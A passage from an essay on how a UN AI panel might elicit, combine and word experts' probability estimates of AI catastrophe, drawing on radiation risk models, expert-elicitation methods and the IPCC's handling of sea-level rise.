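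Much of this is right. A panel that printed "5%" without explanation would lend its authority to a number that nobody can justify the way an insurer can justify a premium. But the argument about track records is strongest for small probabilities, where nobody can use them to tell whether a forecaster who says 1% is more accurate than one who says 1 in a million. A claim of 50% within three years is easier to test. If developers go at full speed and there has been no takeover by November 2029, the odds that Christiano was right, compared with someone who said 1%, should fall by about half.

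A reader who commented under the essay objected differently, saying that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about the size of that risk with and without restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't support that judgment either. They treat the two sides differently because they believe those who want to limit people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk, and a panel that may not prescribe policy can hardly adopt it on governments' behalf.

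Grace argues that governments have to guess, because any decision to regulate a technology or rush it depends on an estimate of how much harm and benefit it will bring, even if nobody writes that estimate down. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who decides. Grace still treats the survey's figures as rough estimates, and would rather they led to more careful analysis than to action based on the exact numbers.

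If a panel refuses to give a number, its readers will supply their own. A minister who reads that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them, and will do so with some probability in mind, perhaps from a headline. Even the critics use numbers to discuss this risk. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, claimed to be an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, and they comment that this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist. That implies a cut-off of around 0.015% for the label, which is not their own estimate of the risk.

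Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to governments also needs numbers. They recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and still helpful if the risk is negligible. To choose such a policy, a government has to know the range. They don't object to published forecasts, but want each one to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing one. They reject a survey average presented by itself. A panel could agree with nearly all of their criticism and still publish the range of estimates, the exact questions, the reasons people gave and its own low opinion of the estimates' reliability.

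### Where the radiation comparison holds

LNT extrapolates from harm that researchers have observed at high doses down to low ones. AI estimates extrapolate in the opposite direction, from small observed harms up to a catastrophe that nobody has seen, and this greatly affects how wrong they can be. A low dose lies between a high dose, where researchers know the risk, and zero, where the extra risk is zero by definition, so the possible curves can differ only so much. For a million people at 10 mSv, the curves in the earlier table ranged from about 120 fewer deaths to 500 more.

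Nothing limits the AI estimates in this way. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. A catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50. If AI disasters followed a regular pattern, as asteroid impacts do, and became ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050 would be about 1 in 26 million. If they became only about three times rarer, it would be about 1 in 6,500. These results differ by a factor of 4,000, and nobody has the data to choose between the two rates of decline.

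The median expert's answer was far higher than either, at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The experts must therefore have had in mind some other route to catastrophe, such as loss of control, rather than extending a trend from small accidents. Small accidents reveal little about such a route, so if it is real, a good safety record in ordinary use would be only weak evidence against it.

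AI researchers also have no equivalent of the 309,932 nuclear workers whose employers recorded their doses. AI affects almost everyone, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and nobody has found a unit of exposure. Exposure could be measured by computing power, the number of agents at work or their freedom to act, but no one knows how much danger a given increase in any of these adds. Researchers could follow the nuclear workers for decades because a gray of radiation means the same today as it did in the 1950s, whereas an AI system may be obsolete before a study of it is finished.

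An estimate of AI risk always includes a guess about what people will do, and publishing the estimate may change what they do. With radiation, a regulator can reduce people's exposure without changing the risk per sievert, so scientists can study the risk and leave the exposure to governments. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product. A panel should therefore state the conditions each figure assumes, as Christiano did by distinguishing full-speed development from a slowdown.

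The parts of the comparison that hold are mostly about how to report estimates. In both fields the answer depends on an assumption that the data can't settle, so readers need to see the results under alternative assumptions. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios show this for AI, roughly as the five curves do for radiation. The warning about small studies also applies to AI. A small study can easily miss the extra deaths that LNT predicts, and several years without an AI catastrophe would be almost as likely under a risk of 0.1% a year as under one of 0.01%. They would be noticeably less likely under a risk of 20% a year, so the highest estimates can be tested soonest.

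## Combining experts' estimates without hiding the spread

A panel can report other people's estimates without producing its own. But the existing surveys asked different people different questions, and a government may want to know what the panel's members think after reading the same evidence. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for finding this out, in which members individually answer defined questions and their reasons are recorded.

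### How a panel would ask its members

One version is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Hanea, Burgman and colleagues set out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts it for AI.

The organisers start by defining the event and the date. "More than 800 million deaths within five years, caused by AI, before the end of 2050" is better than "an AI catastrophe this century", because one member might count a war that began with an AI error as a catastrophe and another might not. Members would still have to agree on what "caused by AI" includes. The question should also state an assumption about policy, such as no new regulation.

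Next they choose the experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. A panel would therefore want people who study security, institutions and past disasters as well as people who build AI systems. Every expert gets the same file of incident reports, test results and the best arguments on each side. The organisers might withhold the medians from published surveys at first, because people tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little.

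Each member then answers alone. When estimating a probability under the IDEA protocol, members give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and then their best estimate, so that the best estimate does not anchor the other two. They also write down their reasons, as the European Food Safety Authority requires for all the methods covered by its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*. The low and high figures are hard to interpret for a one-off event like human extinction, because nobody will ever observe a true probability to compare them with. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues ask for them mainly because giving them makes people think harder about the best estimate.

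A facilitator shows everyone all the answers and leads a discussion of the reasons. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for medical researchers, recommends removing the names at this stage so that nobody defers to a senior or famous colleague. Some disagreements disappear during the discussion because members had understood the question differently. Members then give a second estimate in private, without having to agree. If a panel published both rounds, readers could see how much the members' estimates changed after the discussion.

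This procedure takes time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts used it, and each had to give 50 sets of estimates and reasons for a single model of ransomware attacks. Forty panel members with other jobs could use it for only a handful of questions.

### Whether discussion helps

In the older Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used for their survey of AI risks, the experts don't talk to each other directly. The method originally aimed at consensus, but reviews that Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite found that experts' answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on experts seeing each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

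Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies. Over four years, 150 participants each answered up to 96 of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most participants' accuracy improved after discussion, and those who commented more and shared more material scored better. But the study had no control group that answered twice without talking, so thinking again may have been enough to produce the improvement. Participants also became more confident after discussion, although confidence barely predicted accuracy.

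Discussion can also change people's estimates a lot when nobody can check the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate among 89 people at the Harvard event on AI risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The event was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a different book might have lowered the newcomers' estimates. A panel's estimates could be swayed in the same way if one side writes the background papers, which is a good reason to publish the first round of estimates.

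### Weighting experts by their record

Some experts are better than others at judging what they don't know. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method for identifying them and giving their estimates more weight. The organisers ask calibration questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the organisers already know or soon will. For example, US health officials tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and a group of food-safety experts had to estimate how many were positive (the answer was 200).

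Experts answer each question with a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over ten questions, a good judge's ranges should miss about once. The chance that they would miss seven or more times is about 1 in 110,000, so seven misses are strong evidence that an expert is overconfident. Cooke's method compares each expert's actual misses with the expected number to score statistical accuracy, then multiplies that score by another that rewards narrow ranges. The product determines the expert's weight, and experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

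In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. It is harder to show that weighting experts by performance corrects for this. In an early comparison, Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers judged the results by the same formula that set the weights, and on the same questions.

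*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) fixed the second flaw by setting the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, while equal weights were slightly better for statistical accuracy. That would be a poor trade for a panel mainly concerned with the tail. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), a simulation that used a different measure of success, found that the usual version of the method put almost all the weight on one or two of eight experts and gained little or nothing over equal weights, but a simpler version without the cutoff clearly beat them.

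For extreme AI risk, the main obstacle is finding the calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that ten questions are too few and that detecting a modest difference in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) adds that calibrating experts on the probabilities of events takes far more questions than calibrating them on quantities, such as the number of salmonella samples. The panel also can't draw questions from past AI catastrophes, because there have been none.

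A panel could use short-term questions about AI instead, but the choice of questions would influence the combined estimate. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts predicted progress on AI benchmarks better than superforecasters did, so weights based on benchmarks would pull the estimate towards the AI experts' higher figures for catastrophe. Across all 38 questions with known answers, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute also found that participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk. So far, performance weights cannot reliably show whether the worried or the sceptical members are right.

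### The earthquake procedure

Engineers who build nuclear plants have a related problem, because the earthquakes that matter most to them are very rare. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. US agencies and an industry research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in response, and engineers still use its procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current version.

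In the procedure's usual form for important sites, a small technical team gathers data and models and holds three workshops. At the first, the team identifies the main issues and data. At the second, supporters of rival models defend their models against each other. At the third, the team presents its draft for criticism. It then builds a probability distribution itself rather than averaging the experts' opinions. The distribution should represent "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its outer limits. A separate group of reviewers follows the work throughout and has to confirm in writing that the team considered the relevant views fairly.

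This has an advantage over polling a panel's members, because a SSHAC team would have to find the sceptics and hear their case. A poll will contain no sceptical estimate if none of the members is a strong sceptic.

The difficulty is deciding which views are defensible. Under the guidelines, a team should leave out an indefensible model altogether rather than include it at a low weight to appear open-minded. Seismologists can compare models with earthquake records, but in AI, some serious people would call a 50% chance of catastrophe indefensible and others would call 0.01% indefensible. Excluding either could greatly change a team's result. The guidelines acknowledge that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range, but they require a written justification for every model the team leaves out. The UN AI panel could adopt that requirement without adopting the rest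 of the guidelines.

### Ten estimates and three averages

Suppose that after two rounds, ten panel members give these probabilities of a defined catastrophe by 2100: 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The panel could combine these into a single figure in at least three ways.

The arithmetic mean of the ten estimates is 93.71/10, or 9.4%. The median is 1.5%, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth estimates (1% and 2%).

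The geometric mean of odds takes more steps to calculate. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives 0.0135. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o), so the combined estimate is 1.3%.

| Rule | All ten members | Without the two highest | Without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
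| Arithmetic mean | 9.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Median | 1.5% | 0.75% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.5% | 3.3% |

The two most worried members account for 80% of the arithmetic mean, so leaving them out cuts it to a quarter of its value. Leaving out the two most sceptical members hardly changes it. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends. If the most sceptical member answered one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.3% to 0.4%. If that member answered zero, it would be zero whatever the other nine thought.

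A government that would fund a large safety programme for any risk above 5% would therefore fund it if the panel reported the mean, but not if it reported either of the other two figures. The statistician who chose the rule for combining the estimates would have made the funding decision, probably without intending to.

### The case for each rule

The example of the ten engineers who disagreed about a bridge is a good argument for using the mean. With nine estimates of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 10,000 and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 5,000. But if each engineer is equally likely to be the one who is right, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true risk is 1 in 10, so the overall risk is at least 1 in 100. The mean is also about 1 in 100, while a town that relied on the median or the geometric mean would keep a dangerous bridge open.

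The arithmetic mean also stays consistent when a panel splits a risk into parts. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe from misuse and 9% from loss of control, another gives 9% and 1%, and the two kinds of catastrophe cannot both happen. Both experts put the total at 10%. The arithmetic means are 5% for each kind, which adds up to 10%. The geometric means of odds are about 3.1% each, which adds up to 6.1%, a total neither expert believes. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean in a simpler case, where one expert gives 10% and another gives 1%. The arithmetic mean is then 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

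People who prefer the geometric mean of odds usually point out that estimates of rare events can differ by large multiples. An estimate of 1% is a hundred times one of 0.01%, but replacing one with the other barely changes an arithmetic mean. The geometric rule also handles new evidence better. If a discovery doubled every member's odds, the geometric mean of odds would double too, so the panel would get the same result whether it combined the estimates before or after the discovery. The arithmetic mean gives different results: doubling the odds that correspond to the mean of 9.4% gives 17.1%, while doubling each member's odds and then averaging gives 14.2%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that supporters of geometric averaging call this property "externally Bayesian". They also warn that geometric averaging concentrates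 probability where the experts agree, which is a drawback if the purpose is to show their disagreement.

The median's great advantage is that nobody can move it much by exaggerating. If the member at 50% answered 99%, the median would still be 1.5%. This protects a panel whose members have strong views and know that nobody can check their answers. In the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's forecast by about one standard deviation. But in the bridge example, it would be a mistake to ignore the extreme estimate, as the median does.

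Tests on ordinary forecasts don't settle how to combine estimates of extreme AI risk. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues compared 21 rules on up to three sets of questions and found only small differences between them. The mean and the median were usually among the worst, and the researchers took the median's poor results as some support for the idea that outlying estimates contain useful information. The best rule averages the estimates and then pushes the result away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. It did well because the plain average was already on the right side of 50% at least 84% of the time. Applied to the ten members' estimates, it would push 9.4% down towards zero, and nobody knows whether that would be an improvement. Between 19% and 52% of the events in those tests happened, so they were very different from an unprecedented catastrophe.

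Ranges are even easier to combine badly. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which looks precise but which both experts consider very unlikely. A combined distribution should cover everything from 0 to 11.

Sometimes it is better not to combine estimates. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of how experts judged river restoration, suggests that large differences may reflect separate schools of thought, and that analysts should then work out what follows from each view. The ten members would then tell a government which policies make sense if the risk is around 0.1%, which make sense if it is around 25%, and which make sense either way.

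### Who is on the panel

An average of ten members' estimates describes the wider field only if those ten people are representative of it. The members of the UN AI panel were not chosen to be a representative sample of expert opinion on catastrophe. Balancing regions, sexes and professions is a reasonable way to appoint a UN body, but it doesn't ensure the right proportion of pessimists. There may be no right proportion, because people disagree about who counts as an expert.

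The median resists exaggeration by any one member, but it can be very sensitive to a single appointment when opinion is split into two camps. Suppose each member of an eleven-person panel gives one of the two medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, 20% or 0.12%. With six sceptics and five worried members, the panel's median would be 0.12%. Replacing one sceptic with a worried member would raise it to 20%, while the mean would rise only from 9.2% to 11%.

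Panel members read the same papers, go to the same conferences and sometimes write together, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, then n members provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten members are equivalent to 1.8 independent experts and forty members to 1.95, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why a panel should not treat agreement among forty members as forty independent confirmations.

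Discussion need not make members' estimates less independent. In the intelligence tournament, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found that participants' answers were effectively as correlated before they talked as after. Appointing people who start from different evidence would probably do more for independence than preventing members from talking to each other.

### Publishing every estimate

A panel could avoid many of these problems by publishing all ten estimates with the reasons for them. Readers could then calculate the median or the mean, whichever they prefer, and see whether the members form two camps or are spread out evenly, which no average shows. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues think that combining estimates is often necessary, but they too want to keep the individual estimates alongside the group's figure so that the differences stay visible.

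There is a reasonable case for printing members' names with their estimates. Readers could check whether members who work with AI companies give lower estimates, or members who have built careers on warning about AI give higher ones. Some people already doubt the UN AI panel's independence, and named estimates would give them evidence to examine.

On balance, though, anonymity seems better for the estimates themselves. Members serve in a personal capacity, but they still have employers, funders and governments, and a scientist in an authoritarian country may not be free to call a national AI project dangerous. Even without threats, someone who has defended a figure in public will find it harder to change it next year. Other expert groups have kept estimates anonymous. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), which used Cooke's method, presented the individual judgments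 and weights without names. The UN AI panel could label its members A, B and C, and let anyone who wants to claim an estimate do so. It would have to be careful about adding details, because no more than two members share a nationality, so a country and a profession together could easily identify someone.

One objection is that a list of numbers looks more exact than it is. A member who writes 0.1% has not measured anything, and might have written 0.3% on another day. The panel could reduce this problem by printing each member's low and high figures and by rounding heavily. A deeper objection is that on some topics no expert may know enough to make a useful prediction, a possibility that *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* raises about expert judgment in general. If some members believe this about AI catastrophe, they should be able to decline to answer,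 and the panel should report how many did. If fourteen of forty members considered the question unanswerable, that would be an important finding, and an average of the other 26 members' estimates would conceal it.

Members may also change their estimates if they know the list will be published. They may move towards what they expect their colleagues to write, or choose a dramatic number to attract attention. Secret second estimates should help reduce conformity but do less to discourage attention-seeking. Requiring reasons helps a little, since a member who writes 50% then has to explain why.

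The objection about headlines is probably the most serious in practice. A newspaper could report that a UN scientist puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, or that another considers it 1 in 10,000, and both stories would be accurate. Governments likewise quoted whichever passages of UNSCEAR's 1958 report suited them. But a single average does not prevent misleading headlines. "UN panel sees 9% chance of catastrophe" would suggest that the members had agreed on roughly that figure, when only one of the ten gave an estimate near it. The panel can at least make selective quotation harder by putting the whole list into one sentence or one chart, with no separate line for the highest figure.

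### When an average is useful

When estimates are close together, an average loses little information. If five members gave 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, the mean and median would both be 10% and the geometric mean of odds would be 9.9%, so the choice of averaging method would make little difference.

An average also helps track change. If the same members answer the same question every year and their median rises from 1.5% to 4%, they have become more worried, even if neither figure is accurate. The comparison fails if the membership has changed, so the panel should then calculate the trend using only answers from members who responded both times.

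Some decisions need a single number. A finance ministry comparing an AI safety programme with flood defences has to multiply the size of each loss by its probability. If it gives every panel member's estimate equal weight, it should use the arithmetic mean, because the mean probability multiplied by the loss equals the average of the members' expected losses. The ministry should still repeat the calculation without the highest estimates, to see whether the case for the programme depends on one or two people's judgment.

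If the panel publishes an average, it should choose the averaging rule before anyone sees the estimates. Members who chose afterwards would know that one rule gave 9.4% and another 1.3%, and would find it hard to keep their views on AI risk out of the choice.

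## Wording unlikely but severe outcomes

However a panel combines its members' estimates, many officials will read little more than the sentence that reports the result. The IPCC gives its authors written guidance on wording such sentences, including two fixed sets of terms.

### Likelihood and confidence

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out both scales. The likelihood scale expresses probabilities in words.

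| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale rates how well founded a finding is. Authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. Confidence is not a probability, so two estimates can give the same probability with different levels of confidence. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six. Someone might also guess 17% for a die that a stranger may have loaded, but only with low confidence.

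Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should give a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. If scientists know little about a process or cannot measure it, authors should not assign a confidence level. They should instead report the evidence and the level of agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on. Extreme AI risk seems to belong in this category, so the guidance would probably produce "limited evidence, low agreement" and no number. That wording is honest, but it would be the same whether the disputed estimates were 1% and 5% or 0.01% and 50%.

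The likelihood scale would not help much either, because its lowest term covers everything from 0 to 1%. Two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and 1% would both call it "exceptionally unlikely". If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the first estimate implies 80,000 expected deaths and the second implies 8 million.

The ranges also overlap, so a 0.5% chance counts as "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". In the earlier example, where ten panel members gave estimates from 0.01% to 50%, nine of them could agree to a sentence calling the catastrophe "unlikely".

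This matters less for most climate findings, which concern quantities such as temperature, where the middle of the distribution is informative. Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to describe the tails as well, with numbers where possible, because an improbable outcome can matter greatly if it is very large or irreversible. But they gave authors no words for distinguishing one small probability from another.

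### How readers interpret the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Broomell and Por tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. They showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

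When the sentence gave no numbers, the median reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean 33%, although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as below 10%. Letting readers look up the definitions helped only slightly. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more, and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%. Across all the terms, the share of answers outside the IPCC's range fell from 53% to 41%.

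Some of the sentences had awkward double negatives, such as one stating that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. These could have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

The results also hold beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers placed the IPCC's probability terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing numbers beside the words again brought their interpretations closer to its definitions.

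An author who avoids numbers to sound cautious about a small risk may therefore alarm people. If a panel called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" and meant 5%, many readers would think it meant one chance in three. Even with "below 10%" printed beside the term, at least half the readers in the first experiment would have guessed too high. These experiments did not test "exceptionally unlikely" or any sentence about human extinction, so the size of the error in those cases is unknown. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that readers may interpret the same word differently when the consequences seem worse.

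Budescu recommended always printing a numerical range beside the probability term, and letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows. He also recommended that the IPCC redefine its terms to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, about 40% of answers agreed with definitions based on how Americans use the words, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions. But people use "very unlikely" loosely, so redefining it to match would make the scale even coarser at the low end. For extreme risks, printing the range is therefore the better of the two recommendations.

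Readers can also confuse the two scales. Someone who sees "a rise of 2 metres (low confidence)" may think the rise is improbable, when the label means that the evidence for the figure is weak. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

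### Sea level in the 2007 report

The IPCC's most instructive difficulty in reporting an unlikely but severe outcome concerned sea level. As the climate warms, the sea rises partly because water expands and partly because ice on land, including ice sheets, melts or flows into it. In 2007, scientists had no good models of how quickly the flow from ice sheets could speed up. Five years earlier, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, which floated off the Antarctic Peninsula, had disintegrated within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it had accelerated.

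The IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* included a table projecting sea-level rise by the end of the century of 0.18 to 0.38 m in the lowest-emission scenario and 0.26 to 0.59 m in the highest. In a column heading, the IPCC stated that these ranges excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It left such changes out because it found no basis for them in the published literature, and assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rate of 1993 to 2003.

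Below the table, the IPCC added that the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m if the extra ice flow grew in proportion to global temperature. It then wrote, "Larger values cannot be excluded", and explained that scientists understood too little to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound. The full report (IPCC, 2007) also considered the opposite possibility, that the recent acceleration in ice flow was temporary, which would lower the projection by only 0.02 m. The omitted uncertainty was therefore mostly toward greater sea level rise.

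The IPCC reported all of this accurately and openly. But an engineer designing a sea wall needs a specific height, which "larger values" doesn't provide, and the highest number in the table was 0.59 m.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that numbers like this become fixed in policymakers' minds. They argued that governments by then needed a full account of what scientists did not know, including extreme possibilities that a consensus text may play down, more than they needed proof that scientists agreed. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprinted much of their case. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m. The 2001 summary had given a figure for its possible contribution in later centuries, but the 2007 summary omitted it. The upper end of the range for this century had also come down, just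 as observations were making the models look less adequate.

Oppenheimer and colleagues compared this with the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected its depletion using models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out another class of reactions, which most researchers discounted. After other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the omitted reactions turned out to be needed to explain it. Before 1985, assessments had generally played down the omission.

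A letter in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC had a reasonable explanation for the narrower range, writing that its 2001 ranges would have been similar if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way. The critics' argument about consensus is also hard to prove, because a panel restricted to published work might have left out the same processes even if nobody had needed to agree. But their complaint about the effect on readers is valid whatever the reason for the omission.

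The UN AI panel also reviews published research, so if it reported only risks with a solid published basis, it could leave out poorly understood ones in the same way.

### From "larger values" to a number

The critics had pointed out that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation, and Bamber and Aspinall soon tried it in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013). They asked 26 leading ice-sheet scientists for estimates, and thirteen answered both rounds, two years apart. Their answers, weighted by Cooke's method, gave a median contribution from the ice sheets of 29 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Adding high estimates for glaciers and the expansion of seawater brought the total to 1.32 m.

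Bamber and Aspinall wrote that sea-level rise much faster than the median estimate "cannot be ruled out". In the next sentence, they gave a 5% chance that by 2100 the ice sheets would be adding at least 17.6 mm a year to sea level. Sea level rose by about 3.1 mm a year from all causes between 1993 and 2003, so a reader could see both how bad the outcome would be and how likely the experts thought it was.

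The 84 cm figure depended heavily on how the experts' answers were analysed. De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the same thirteen experts' answers in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*. When they gave every expert equal weight and used a method that kept the disagreement visible, the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded fell to 53 cm. When they kept the original weights but fitted the probability curves differently, it rose to 117 cm. The difference came from the lowest value each curve allowed, which the organisers had never asked the experts about.

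De Vries and van de Wal also found that a few experts with very high estimates had received relatively large weights, and wrote that the experts disagreed so widely about the upper end that "we do not know" would not be far from the truth. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* with clarifications and a further analysis of their critics' method. Whichever method is better, a panel that publishes a figure for the tail should also publish how much that figure changes when the analyst makes a different reasonable choice.

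More research did not lower the estimated chance of extreme sea-level rise. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned 22 experts at workshops in the United States and Britain and concluded that uncertainty had grown. For a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, the median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. When other causes were included, the chance of a total rise above 2 m was at least 5%.

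They also asked how likely one source of ice loss was to be extreme if another was. Accounting for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. A panel that assumed AI risks were independent could likewise underestimate the combined risk of extreme outcomes.

The IPCC finally gave a figure in its 2021 report, which said that under very high emissions, a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. It attached low confidence to the figure. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the likely range as 0.55 to 0.90 m in a high-emission scenario, counting only processes that the IPCC could model with medium confidence. With the low-confidence processes included and very high emissions, the estimated chance of exceeding 1.61 m was 17%.

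The figures published over these years describe different points in the distribution, so they do not form a single rising forecast. The IPCC's 2013 and 2019 figures are as reported in *Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise*, a New Zealand study.

| Source | Upper figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | 0.59 m | Top of the model range, without faster ice flow |
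| IPCC, 2013 | 0.98 m | Top of the likely range |
| IPCC, 2019 | 1.10 m | Top of the likely range |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | Over 2 m | 5% chance of being exceeded, at 5 °C of warming |
| IPCC, 2021 | 1.61 m | 17% chance of being exceeded, with very high emissions and low-confidence processes |

The 2021 sentence still has no probability, and readers may misread "low confidence" in the way described above. But it includes a height, a date, an emissions scenario and a reason, which the 2007 sentence did not. A port authority can work out what a 2 m rise would do to its docks, and a scientist can tell which research might remove the 2 m figure from the next report.

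### Do scientists understate risks?

The climate scientist James Hansen thought the sea-level problem was part of a wider habit, which he called "scientific reticence". He argued that excessive caution could help to lock in disasters (Hansen, 2007). In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and scepticism so highly that they tend to underpredict alarming changes, even when nobody puts pressure on them.

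Some of the sea-level evidence supports this. For 1961 to 2003, the IPCC's 2007 estimates of the separate causes added up to a rise of 1.1 mm a year, while the measured rise was 1.8 mm. Later reports also raised the upper projections for 2100, but that doesn't prove the earlier ones were too low, because nobody can check them yet.

The IPCC has not always understated climate change. Its early reports projected warming of 0.15 to 0.3 °C per decade for 1990 to 2005, and actual warming was about 0.2 °C per decade, in the lower half of that range. Its 2007 assessment overstated the threat to Himalayan glaciers, claiming that they could disappear by 2035. The IPCC disowned that claim in 2010.

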